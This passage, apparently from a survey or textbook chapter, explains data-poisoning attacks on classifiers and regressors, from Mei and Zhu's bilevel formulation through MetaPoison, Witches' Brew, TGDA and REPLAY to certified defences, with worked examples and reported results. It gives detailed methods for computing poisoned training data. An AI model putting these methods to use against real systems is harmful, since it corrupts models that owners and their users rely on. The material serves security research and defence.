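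In general, there is no theoretical guarantee of more than this. Grazzi and colleagues prove that their version of the method approaches a stationary point, where small steps no longer help, and Costa and colleagues note that Mei and Zhu did not certify their logistic-regression attack as globally optimal. The word "optimal" therefore describes the problem Mei and Zhu posed better than the solutions they computed. Certifying a global optimum takes an exact solver, which must handle products of unknown data and unknown weights. Even *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) has to deal with products of three unknowns.

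Like a machine teacher, the attacker must know the learner exactly, and the learner must train to its optimum. Mei and Zhu call full knowledge of the learning algorithm a strong assumption and treat it as a starting point.

### The logistic regression case

Logistic regression satisfies the mathematical conditions, and every piece of the hypergradient has a short formula. Let the labels be yᵢ = ±1 and leave out the offset, which a constant feature can replace. The training objective is

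O_L = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + ρ‖w‖².

Write pᵢ for the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example i, so that pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)). Setting the gradient to zero gives

−Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)yᵢxᵢ + 2ρw = 0.

Differentiating this again with respect to w gives the Hessian,

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ + 2ρI.

The sum can't have negative eigenvalues, and the penalty adds 2ρ to each of them, so H is always invertible. The cross-derivative for example i has two parts, because moving xᵢ changes both xᵢ itself and the probability pᵢ:

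Bᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢwᵀ − (1 − pᵢ)yᵢI.

Hence the weights respond to the example according to

∂w/∂xᵢ = −H⁻¹Bᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)H⁻¹(yᵢI − pᵢxᵢwᵀ).

Mei and Zhu set the risk to ½‖w − w*‖² for a target w*, and the effort to (γ/2) times the sum of all squared changes in the features. With v = H⁻¹(w − w*), the hypergradient for example i is

(1 − pᵢ)[yᵢv − pᵢ(xᵢ·v)w] + γ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰),

where xᵢ⁰ is the original input. The last term pulls the example back towards where it started, so the attacker makes a change only if it moves the model enough.

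The factor 1 − pᵢ shows which examples are useful to the attacker. It is 0.01 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 for an example on the boundary. Slightly moving an example that the model already classifies correctly with confidence therefore has little effect.

In a support vector machine, the learned weights are w = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ. Mei and Zhu differentiate this with the multipliers aᵢ held fixed, so the derivative of each weight with respect to the same feature of example i is aᵢyᵢ. This is zero unless the example is on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues also account for how the multipliers of examples on the margin change.

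### Flattening a line by hand

Least-squares regression is simpler still, because the trained model has an explicit formula. For example, the three points with x = (−2, −1, 3) and y = (2, 1, −3) lie exactly on the line y = −x. An attacker wants to hide the downward trend and may change only the y values, by amounts δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃).

The x values sum to zero, so the fitted slope is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ². Before the attack this is −14/14 = −1. After the attack it is

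−1 + (−2δ₁ − δ₂ + 3δ₃)/14.

To make the line flat, the attacker needs −2δ₁ − δ₂ + 3δ₃ = 14. Many choices of δ satisfy this equation, and the effort function determines which of them is optimal.

Suppose first that effort is the sum of squared changes. The most efficient δ then points in the same direction as x, since any component at right angles to x adds effort without affecting the slope. Setting δ = cx gives 14c = 14, so c = 1 and δ = (−2, −1, 3). The attacker changes every point, and the new y values are all zero. The total effort is 14.

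If effort is the sum of absolute changes, a unit of change adds the same effort at every point. It contributes 3 to the required 14 at the third point but only 2 or 1 at the others, so the attacker should put the entire change into the third point, with δ = (0, 0, 14/3). The new y values are (2, 1, 5/3), and the fitted line is flat at a height of 14/9. The effort is 14/3, or about 4.7, compared with 6 for the attack that changes every point. If effort is the sum of squared changes, however, changing only the third point takes 196/9, or about 21.8, compared with the other attack's 14.

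Mei and Zhu carried out both attacks on a real record of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares fits the 101 entries with a slope of −0.1 days per year, a warming trend. Both attacks made the slope zero. The optimal attack pivoted all the points under squared effort, but changed only the last year's value, by a large amount, under absolute effort.

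By the same calculation, if the slope is exactly −0.1, the squared-effort attack changes no year by more than 5 days, while the absolute-effort attack has to add about 172 days to the figure for 2000. Anyone who plots the data would notice the second attack. The first is much harder to see, but it requires access to the whole record. An attacker who chooses an effort function is therefore also guessing how the owner will check the data. Mei and Zhu suggest that owners compute which items an optimal attack would change and have analysts look at those first.

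### Wine and spam

Mei and Zhu's other two experiments needed the gradient method. One used data on 1,600 wines, each with 11 numerical features, such as alcohol content, and a label for whether its quality score was above a threshold. The fictional attacker wanted a support vector machine to base its predictions on alcohol content alone. To get target weights for the attack, Mei and Zhu relabelled the wines using only alcohol content and trained a separate classifier on them.

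The computed attack brought the attacker's risk to zero with an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point with zero hinge loss under the target weights, needed an effort of 515. The computed attack needed 28% less effort, mostly because it changed only the alcohol values.

The attack still made large changes to the data. Mei and Zhu define effort in this experiment as 0.05 times the sum of squared changes, with each feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the reported figure follows that definition, the squared changes add up to 7,400, so a typical wine moved by about two standard deviations.

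The other experiment used 4,601 emails with 57 features, mostly the frequencies of particular words. The attacker wanted a logistic-regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit", which helps identify spam. The target weights were those of a filter trained on the same emails with the frequency of "credit" set to zero. That altered data set was also the baseline attack, since training on it produces exactly the target weights. The baseline required an effort of 390, while the computed attack reached zero risk with an effort of 232, about 40% less.

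The attack lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the correlation disappeared, rather than deleting the word everywhere. Mei and Zhu observe that an analyst who knew where to look could notice such changes.

In both comparisons, the gradient method found changes that required less effort than those made by a simple rule, although neither rule was designed to minimise effort. The comparisons don't show how much damage an attacker with a small share of the data could do, because the attacker could alter every example and Mei and Zhu measured success by distance to the target weights.

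Grazzi and colleagues later tested an attacker who could alter a fixed 20% of the training set, adding noise of limited size to 9,000 of 45,000 MNIST images without changing their labels. The attacker aimed to maximise a linear classifier's loss on 15,000 validation images. The test compared six bilevel solvers, each with the same computing budget and 200 random settings. The best attack reduced test accuracy to 76.8%, while the weakest left it at 90.9%. Since all six were solving the same problem, a weak attack may just reflect a weak solver and is poor evidence that a learner is robust.

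### Poisoning linear classifiers without the lower level

Repeated retraining takes a lot of computation and may not be necessary for simple models. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) that an attacker who wants to raise a linear classifier's overall error does not need to solve the bilevel problem. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, places examples with one class's label where the other class is densest. A linear classifier cannot give two labels to the same region, so it can no longer separate the classes cleanly.

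The attacker estimates the density from its own sample of data and doesn't need the owner's training set or model. To save more time, BetaPoisoning builds each poisoned image as a combination of a few real ones. The attacker then optimises 15 numbers instead of 784 pixel values for MNIST, and 30 instead of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

Cinà and colleagues compared it with bilevel attacks on linear support vector machines and logistic regression, using pairs of classes from both datasets. The training sets had 400 digits or 300 photographs. In the timing runs, the attacker added 100 poisoned digits or 75 poisoned photographs, which made up λ = 20% of the combined training set in each case. The table gives the ranges of average running times over two pairs of classes and two penalty strengths.

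| Data and classifier | Bilevel attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, support vector machine | 123–168 s | 11 s |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 261–460 s | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, support vector machine | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

In the slowest case, the bilevel attack took almost five hours and BetaPoisoning about seven seconds. The two attacks did comparable damage on MNIST, and BetaPoisoning did better when the classifier's penalty on large weights was weak.

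This is surprising because its points lie far from where the bilevel objective favours placing them. In Cinà and colleagues' two-dimensional example, a point near the edge of the allowed region gives the highest validation loss, but BetaPoisoning puts its point in the middle of a class. No heuristic can beat the true optimum of the bilevel problem on the attacker's own objective under the same limits. If a heuristic does more damage, either the solver stopped short of the optimum or validation loss was a poor substitute for test error. Stopping short is quite plausible here, since Biggio and colleagues' method optimises several points one after another and may settle at a local maximum each time.

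The result therefore weakens the case for computationally heavy solvers on this one task, but not the case for the two-level formulation. BetaPoisoning has no target model or chosen input, and no effort term to keep its changes small. Every poisoned point is a typical member of one class with the label of another, so the attacker must control the labels, and the method can't produce the attacks on wine and spam that change only features. Cinà and colleagues tested it only on linear classifiers and left nonlinear ones to future work.

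The KKT method is difficult to apply to neural networks because their training objective is nonconvex and training usually stops before reaching an exact optimum. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) instead differentiates through the training steps.

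## Computing poisoned data for neural networks

The implicit method works only if training ends at an optimum where the Hessian H is invertible. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. Their loss is also non-convex, so the method's equation doesn't determine which weights training will reach.

H is also enormous, with one row and one column per weight. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Luis Muñoz-González, Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with more than 450,000 weights. Its Hessian has about 200 billion entries, which would fill 800 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. H often has no inverse anyway. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the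 weights out of it changes no prediction. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss is therefore flat in that direction, and H has no inverse at any optimum.

An attacker can avoid storing H by using an iterative solver that only needs products of H with vectors. But the implicit formula still assumes that training has converged, and training usually stops early. In the single-example ridge regression from the last section, the fully trained weight at x = 2 is 0.4, and it falls at a rate of 0.12 per unit of x. If training starts from w = 0 and takes gradient steps of size 0.05, the weight after one step is 0.1x, which rises at a rate of 0.1 per unit of x. An attacker who used the implicit formula would therefore move x the wrong way. After ten steps the rate is −0.117, close to the formula's answer.

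The trained network also depends on its random starting weights and on the order of the examples, and the attacker usually knows neither. The attacker therefore needs data that work on most of the networks training might produce, rather than the best data for one of them.

### Differentiating backwards through training

Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped the optimum and differentiated the training steps themselves. Each step is wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇O_L(D, wₜ), an ordinary formula, so the chain rule applies to the whole sequence. The calculation starts from the last weights, w_T, with u = ∇R_A(w_T) and a running total s = 0. It then goes back through the steps one at a time:

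s ← s − ηBₜᵀu, and then u ← (I − ηHₜ)u,

where Hₜ and Bₜ are the Hessian and the cross-derivative at wₜ. When it reaches the start of training, s is the hypergradient (plus the gradient of any effort term). Nothing needs inverting, and the answer is correct for a learner that stops after exactly T steps.

The difficulty is memory, because the backward pass needs every intermediate set of weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues recomputed them by running gradient descent in reverse, adding each step back instead of subtracting it. The reversal is only approximate, though smaller steps reduce the error. In the ridge example, training goes from 0.2 to 0.3 in its second step, but a reverse step from 0.3 lands on 0.25, because the gradient at 0.3 is smaller than the one at 0.2. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that even plain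 stochastic gradient descent is not reversible, and that methods that are reversible in theory run into numerical precision problems.

To save time, the 2017 attack also stopped training early, after 60 to 200 steps in most of the tests, and computed one poisoned point at a time. It worked on small models. With 100 training emails and about 15% of the data under the attacker's control, the error of two linear spam filters rose to as much as 30%, and the error of a network with ten hidden units rose to 25%. But ten poisoned digits added to 1,000 clean ones barely changed the error of the 450,000-weight network, while the error of a logistic regression in the same test rose from 2% to 4.3%.

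Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later ran the attack on the full MNIST dataset. At a ratio of ε_d = 3%, it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points and took 2,153 hours, about three months. They also found that the attack grew weaker as the training set grew, even at a fixed ratio, so the early results on 100 or 1,000 examples probably overstated the danger to larger systems.

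### Two steps ahead, averaged over 24 networks

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) had a narrower goal: to make a network classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. Their attack was instance-targeted because it aimed at a single photograph, and clean-label because it made only slight changes to correctly labelled photographs of dogs.

The attack looks only two training steps ahead. The attacker keeps 24 networks, each at a different stage of training. It copies each one, trains the copy for two steps on data that include the poisoned images, and measures the copy's loss on the bird image with the label "dog". The attacker then uses the gradient of the average loss to change the pixels of the poisoned images. After each change, all 24 networks train normally for another epoch, which is one pass through the data, and any network that has finished training restarts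 from new random weights.

A two-step look-ahead can give derivatives of opposite sign at different stages of training. In the ridge example, the derivative after two steps is +0.07 starting from w = 0 and −0.09 starting from the trained weight of 0.4. Averaging over stages is a way to find changes that help at most of them. Huang and colleagues also averaged because images computed against a single network overfitted to its weights at that moment and failed on newly initialised networks. They argue that a long, exact look-ahead through one training run would also overfit, and that numerical errors build up with every extra step.

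When Huang and colleagues altered 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, between 40% and 90% of their attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. They trained networks from scratch for each test, and accuracy on other images hardly changed. Below 1%, the success rate dropped sharply, though a few attacks worked with 0.01%, or five images.

Computing 500 poisoned images took about six GPU-hours, or five if the attacker loaded pretrained networks. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, put the total computation at nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. The method would be prohibitively slow on a larger dataset. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would take more than 500 GPU-days.

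### Matching a gradient

*Witches' Brew* has the same kind of target but needs no look-ahead. An attacker who could add the bird to the training set with the label "dog" would succeed, because the learner would fit it like any other example. A clean-label restriction rules this out, but the attacker can try to change the learner in the same way by other means.

Let a be the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled bird, and let g_P be the sum of the gradients of the poisoned dogs, which keep their correct labels. The attack takes one network already trained on clean data, holds its weights fixed, and changes the dogs' pixels to maximise the cosine of the angle between the two:

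(a · g_P) / (‖a‖‖g_P‖).

It matches directions rather than lengths because gradients vary enormously in size over the course of training.

A standard bound explains why this can work. If g is the gradient of the whole training loss and M limits the curvature of the loss on the mislabelled bird, a training step of size α changes the latter loss by at most

−α(a · g) + ½Mα²‖g‖².

This is negative when a · g is positive and α is small enough. The learner then moves towards the attacker's goal just by fitting its own data.

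The argument requires a · g to stay positive at the weights reached during training, but the attack computes the alignment at only one set of weights. The clean images also contribute to g and outnumber the poisoned ones by a hundred to one or more. Whether the alignment lasts therefore has to be tested, and Geiping and colleagues measured it in a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network. With clean data, the average alignment turned negative after the early part of training. With poisoned data, it stayed positive throughout.

 

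The attack needs much less computation than *MetaPoison* because each update involves only the poisoned images and a single fixed network. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four GPU-hours. The attack altered 0.05% of the images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255, and succeeded on 80% of newly trained ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, it altered 1% of the images and succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison*.

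### Attacker and learner as a game

Lu and colleagues returned to the goal of lowering overall accuracy, which neither of these attacks pursues. They described poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing data, and the learner follows by training on them. This is mathematically the same bilevel problem, but the description emphasizes who moves first.

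Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) alternates between the attacker and the learner. The attacker takes one step along −BᵀH⁻¹∇L, where L is the loss on validation data, and the learner then takes 20 ordinary training steps. The attacker's direction is the implicit hypergradient, and an iterative solver handles the inverse. TGDA computes this direction at the current weights instead of at an optimum, so the formula is not guaranteed to be correct.

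To produce many points at once, Lu and colleagues trained a second network that turns clean images into poisoned ones without changing their labels. The attacker adjusts this network's weights instead of individual pixels, so the running time doesn't depend on the number of poisoned points.

At ε_d = 3%, TGDA, the 2022 attack mentioned at the start, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points and a small convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.11 points. *MetaPoison*, adapted to the same goal, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by only 2.05 points. TGDA's computation took 162 hours on eight GPUs for CIFAR-10 and 75 hours for MNIST, the latter far less time than the much weaker back-gradient attack took.

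The attack lowered the same MNIST network's accuracy by 1.11 points when the attacker led, but by only 0.47 when the learner led. When both players had the same loss function, a simplification that works for some linear models, the attack failed and the network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points.

The inverse Hessian remains the slow part of these methods. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) replaces the iterative solver with KFAC, a structured approximation of the network's curvature, and includes TGDA-style poisoning on MNIST and CIFAR-10 among its test problems.

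### Exact gradients through a long training run

Engstrom and colleagues returned to differentiating through every training step, and solved the memory problem without reversing the steps. A computer can repeat a training run exactly if the starting weights, data order and all other random choices are fixed, so their algorithm, REPLAY, can discard intermediate states and recompute them as needed during the backward pass.

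Suppose a training run passes through 1,024 states, each consisting of the weights and any optimiser variables. REPLAY can divide the run into 32 segments of 32 states and save only the first state of each. It then reruns the last segment, keeps all 32 of its states, differentiates backwards through them and deletes them. It repeats this for each earlier segment, working back to the first. Memory never holds more than about 64 states, and the forward computation amounts to two training runs.

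Longer runs need segments nested within segments. With k segments at each level, a run of T steps requires storing about k·log_k(T) states and takes about log_k(T) times the forward computation. For T = 1,024 and k = 2, that is about 20 stored states and ten forward runs. Differentiating through a step that itself contains a gradient also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The method is therefore much slower than training once, but Engstrom and colleagues report exact gradients for models with billions of parameters and runs of thousands of steps.

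### Why the training has to be smooth

For standard training routines, the exact gradients of the final loss with respect to the training data were often infinite and generally useless for improving the data. If tiny changes to the training images make the loss jump up and down, its slope at one point is a poor guide to what happens after a step of any useful size.

Engstrom and colleagues call a training routine metasmooth if this slope changes slowly. To measure it, they train three times, on the original data, on data shifted by a small amount h in a random direction, and on data shifted by 2h. For each weight j they check whether the two successive changes have the same sign, and compute

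S = Σⱼ dⱼ · sign(first change in wⱼ) · sign(second change in wⱼ).

Here dⱼ is the size of the weight's overall change, scaled so that the dⱼ sum to 1. A value of 1 means every weight kept moving in the same direction, and −1 means every weight reversed direction.

They then searched over design choices for networks that scored well. Scores rose with wider layers, a scaled-down final output, and batch normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside the network) placed before the nonlinear units instead of after them. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. The attacker's gradient steps could also raise the loss more in networks with higher scores.

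### The poisoning experiment

Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace a fixed set of 1,000 training images, a share of λ = 2.5%, with any valid images and labels. In each round, the method trained a nine-layer network, ResNet-9, on the mixed data and used REPLAY to differentiate its validation loss with respect to the 1,000 examples. It then moved the examples a small step in the direction that increased the loss. After each round, Engstrom and colleagues measured test accuracy on a new network trained with different starting weights and a different data order.

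The attack lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. The baseline attack, Gradient Canceling, lowered accuracy by less than one point. It first picks a bad model and then looks for data that keep training at that model. Its inventors had reported more damage, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that every poisoned image have valid pixel values.

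They describe the result as a tenfold improvement, which is fair relative to that baseline. The improvement over TGDA's 5.54 points is much smaller, and the comparison favours the newer experiment because TGDA added images instead of replacing them and had to keep the original labels. The networks also differed. Even so, the newer attack caused a loss of 14.4 points by poisoning 2.5% of the data, which is nearly six points per percentage point of poison, compared with about two for TGDA.

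A real attacker can't make the owner choose a smooth training routine, so Engstrom and colleagues put the same 1,000 images into the training set of a standard version of the network. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 70% of the damage remained.

### When the owner trains differently

Other attacks have lost much more of their effectiveness. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) repeated four published attacks under common conditions, then changed one thing at a time. Most of the four worked by feature collision or as backdoors, without a hypergradient. A feature collision alters training images until the network's internal representation of them resembles that of the target. The basic feature-collision attack succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting, but only 51% when the network was trained with stochastic gradient descent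 and data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly shifting and flipping images. A refinement of it fell from 88% to 19%. One backdoor attack fell from 69% to 18% when the owner used a ResNet-18 instead of the older network in the original paper.

Data augmentation also weakens gradient matching, but the attacker can prepare for it. When Geiping and colleagues computed poisoned CIFAR-10 images without accounting for augmentation, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against owners who didn't use it and 32.5% of the time against owners who did. Applying random shifts and flips while computing the images raised the second rate to 91%.

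A change of architecture is harder for the attacker to allow for. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, which limits pixel changes to 8 and alters 1% of the images, poison computed against a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that architecture, 36% on the fairly similar MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11, an older design. Poison computed against a mixture of all three succeeded 49%, 38% and 35% of the time, respectively, but the attacker still has to guess which architectures to include. In a test on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its training method, the trained model ranked the attacker's chosen wrong label first in one run out of five.

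TGDA's results on MNIST show how lopsided transfer can be. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at ε_d = 3%.

| Poison computed against | Loss on logistic regression | Loss on fully connected network | Loss on convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

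Poison computed against the convolutional network did more damage to logistic regression than poison computed against logistic regression itself. The attack on logistic regression therefore can't have been optimal, even though logistic regression is the easiest of the three models to attack. In 2017, however, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that points computed against a convolutional network did no more harm to logistic regression than random label flips. These results don't support a general rule about which kind of model makes the best stand-in for the target.

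Two 2026 papers apply these methods beyond image classifiers. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* differentiates backwards through training to adjust both the inputs and the target values of a regression model. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, a defender poisons a physical system's data to keep an intruder from learning an accurate model of the system. The defender has no access to the intruder's model. Across 30 newly trained networks with independent seeds, the computed changes degraded the intruder's model more than Gaussian noise of the same magnitude.

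## How close known attacks come to the worst case, with and without data filters

TGDA's attack on logistic regression did less damage than poison computed for a different model, so it must have fallen short of the worst case, but this comparison doesn't show by how much. The shortfall is the difference between A, the damage from the best attack a search has found, and O, the damage from the best possible attack under the same rules. O is usually impossible to compute, so researchers instead measure the distance from A to B, a proven upper limit on the damage any such attack can do. Since A ≤ O ≤ B, an owner who knows only A has a lower limit on the worst-case damage but no upper limit.

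### A problem small enough to solve exactly

Some databases use a learned index to find records. The database keeps its keys (customer numbers, say) in sorted order, fits a line that predicts each key's position from its value, and searches near the predicted position. A worse fit makes the search longer. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies an attacker who adds keys to maximize the line's mean squared error. Each added key also moves every later key up one position.

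A line fitted to the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, whose positions are 1 to 7, has an error of 0.128. The best single key to add is 12, which raises the error to 0.298. A greedy attacker keeps 12 and adds the best second key, 10, for an error of 0.560. The best pair is 37 and 38, with an error of 0.602. The greedy attacker misses this pair because adding 12 alone raises the error very slightly more than adding 37 alone (0.2984 against 0.2978).

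The same thing happens when the line is fitted to minimise its largest error instead of its mean squared error. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026), by the same researchers, gives an example with the keys 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39. The best pair to add is 33 and 34, but neither is an optimal choice when only one key is added. An attacker who adds points one at a time and never revises them is therefore not guaranteed to find the optimum, even with seven numbers and a straight line.

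For mean squared error, Sato and colleagues prove that every key in an optimal attack touches an honest key, either directly or through a run of other added keys. Sliding an isolated block of added keys in one direction or the other always increases the error. This leaves few enough candidates to find the optimum by exhaustive search in small cases. Across 3,000 such cases, the greedy attack sometimes fell short of the optimum but always reached at least 93.3% of it, and their proven upper bound on the error was never more than 9.2% above the optimum. In larger tests, where they couldn't compute the optimum, the bound was 3% above the greedy attack on average and 25% at worst.

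The gap between the attack and the upper bound is wider for the PGM-index, which covers the keys with many short line segments. An attack that added 10% more keys multiplied the number of segments by up to 120. The upper bound was at most 1.92 times what the attack achieved, so the attack reached at least 52% of the optimum in every case tested.

### Logistic regression: an exact problem that no solver has finished

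Costa and colleagues tried to find the true optimal attack on logistic regression. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points with fixed labels and chooses features between 0 and 1 to maximise the trained model's loss on the honest training data. The condition for optimal training can exactly replace the training problem inside the attacker's problem, but it contains the curved sigmoid function and products of the unknown features with other unknown quantities. Their reformulation removes the sigmoid and confines the products to a few equations.

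For an example x with label y = ±1, let u = −y(w·x), so that its loss is log(1 + eᵘ). Let q be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, which is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Instead of imposing this curved equation, Costa and colleagues let q be any number between 0 and 1 and use the expression

log(1 + eᵘ) + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) − qu.

It is never negative, and it is zero only when q has the correct value. Requiring the sum over all examples to be at most zero therefore forces every q to be correct. The products qu are still a problem, but the condition for optimal training, −Σ qyx + 2ρw = 0, removes them. Taking its inner product with w gives Σ qu = −2ρ‖w‖², and the requirement becomes

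Σ [log(1 + eᵘ) + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)] + 2ρ‖w‖² ≤ 0.

This constraint is convex. A similar substitution makes the attacker's objective concave, which is the convenient shape for maximisation.

The training condition still contains the product qx for each poisoned point. Costa and colleagues call this product h and let the attacker choose h instead of x, which makes the condition linear. That leaves one bilinear equation per poisoned point, qu = −y(w·h), which multiplies unknowns by other unknowns. Without these equations the problem would be convex.

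A global solver handles such products by enclosing them in convex regions, computing a ceiling, splitting the ranges of the unknowns and repeating. Costa and colleagues ran one on eight datasets, with ε_d from 5% to 20%, using two formulations and two sets of bounds on the unknowns. None of the 128 runs certified an optimum within an hour. The table shows total losses on the honest training data for four of the datasets at ε_d = 5%. The simple ceiling comes from a formula that needs no optimisation. The solver never improved on this ceiling with the direct formulation.

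| Data | Best attack found | Simple ceiling | Ceiling from the reformulation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-tumour records | 45.6 | 149.0 | 73.8 | 62% |
| Banknotes | 210.0 | 300.1 | 248.6 | 18% |
| Spam | 913.0 | 1,004.4 | 967.4 | 6% |
| Stock-index direction | 262.0 | 273.1 | 272.9 | 4% |

Across datasets and doses, the gap between the best attack and the ceiling ranged from 4.2% to 78.3% with the reformulation, compared with 4.2% to 227% for the direct version. The small gap for the stock index is less impressive than it looks, because there was hardly any room between the attack and the ceiling to begin with. The clean model is right only 51% of the time, and a model that gives both labels equal probability would have a loss of about 260 on these data.

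Certifying that an attack is optimal would also show only that it maximizes the loss, not that it causes the most mistakes. On the spam data, raising ε_d from 5% to 20% increased the average loss a local solver achieved from about 908 to 998, but the drop in test accuracy stayed at 26 to 27 points.

### Swapping the order of play

An upper bound on the worst case is easier to compute than the exact worst case. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) consider an owner who discards every point outside an allowed set F and then trains with a convex loss. Let L_c(θ) be the average loss on the n honest points, and let the attacker add ε_d·n points from F.

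The derivation starts by giving the attacker credit for the poison's own loss. Losses are never negative, so for the trained model θ̂,

L_c(θ̂) ≤ L_c(θ̂) + ε_d · (average loss on the poison).

The attacker now maximises exactly the quantity that the learner minimises. This turns the two-level problem into a zero-sum game, whose value is

M = max over poison in F of min over θ of [L_c(θ) + ε_d · (average loss on the poison)].

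In this game the learner chooses θ after seeing the poison. Making the learner go first can only help the attacker, so M is at most the smallest value of

U(θ) = L_c(θ) + ε_d · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ((x, y); θ).

Against a fixed model θ, the attacker does best by putting every poisoned point where the loss is highest. The resulting loss, U(θ), is an upper bound on M for any θ, so the θ with the lowest U gives the best certificate.

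Online learning finds a good θ and an attack at the same time. In each round, the algorithm finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model and records U. It then takes a step to lower the model's combined loss on the honest data and that point. After ε_d·n rounds, the lowest recorded value, U*, is the certificate, and the collected points are the attack.

The attack is nearly optimal in this game because of a standard quantity called regret, the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total for the best single model chosen afterwards. The learner's average loss per round is an average of recorded U values, so it is at least U*. The best single model chosen afterwards is just the model trained on the honest data plus the collected points, and its loss can't exceed M. Therefore

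training loss on the poisoned set ≤ M ≤ U*,

and the two ends differ by at most the regret divided by the number of rounds. With suitable step sizes this average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

The certificate can overstate the damage even when an attack matches it exactly. Suppose 100 honest numbers all equal 50, the filter allows anything from 0 to 100, and the learner takes the median. Adding three zeros leaves the median at 50, so the loss on the honest numbers stays at zero. But each added zero has a loss of 50, so M and U* both equal 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. The bound is informative about real damage only if the trained model fits the poison well.

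### What the certificate assumes

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter with two parts. The sphere part discards points too far from the centre of their class. The slab part does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. In the first experiments the filter was an "oracle" that used the true centres, so the attacker couldn't influence it.

With this filter, two image tasks were robust even at ε_d = 30%. The certified limit on test error was 7% for telling the digit 1 from 7 and 10% for telling dogs from fish, and no attempted attack raised test error above 4%. The trained models fitted the poisoned data almost perfectly except when it was present in small amounts, so the bound was quite tight.

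Film reviews were much easier to attack. On 25,000 reviews from IMDB, adding 3% poisoned data raised a support vector machine's test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to get past the oracle. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. These irrelevant features give the attacker more room to place poisoned points without moving the class centres further apart. The ceiling was well above what the attack achieved, partly because it ignores the restriction that word counts must be whole numbers.

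The certificates hold only if test loss is close to training loss on honest data, which requires enough data and a limit on the size of the weights. Discarding honest outliers also must not change the model much, the loss must be convex, and the worst allowed point must be one that can be found. Calculating a certificate requires the clean data, which an owner under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues present the method as a tool for designing defences rather than a guarantee for a deployed system.

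The assumption about the filter matters most at large doses. A real owner estimates the class centres from the poisoned data, so poisoned points can shift the centres and rotate the slab until it admits points it should reject. With such a filter, the digit and dog-fish tasks remained safe at ε_d up to 5%. At 30%, the attack raised the error to 22% on the dog-fish task and to 40% on the digits, where the certified limit with the oracle was 7%.

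This danger would not have shown up with a weaker attack. The same researchers later ran a gradient-based attack on the digits with the same amount of poisoned data, updating the filter after each step, and it raised the error by only 7.5 points. The 2017 attack, which used a specialised solver for this problem, raised it by 39 points.

### Attackers who plan for the filter

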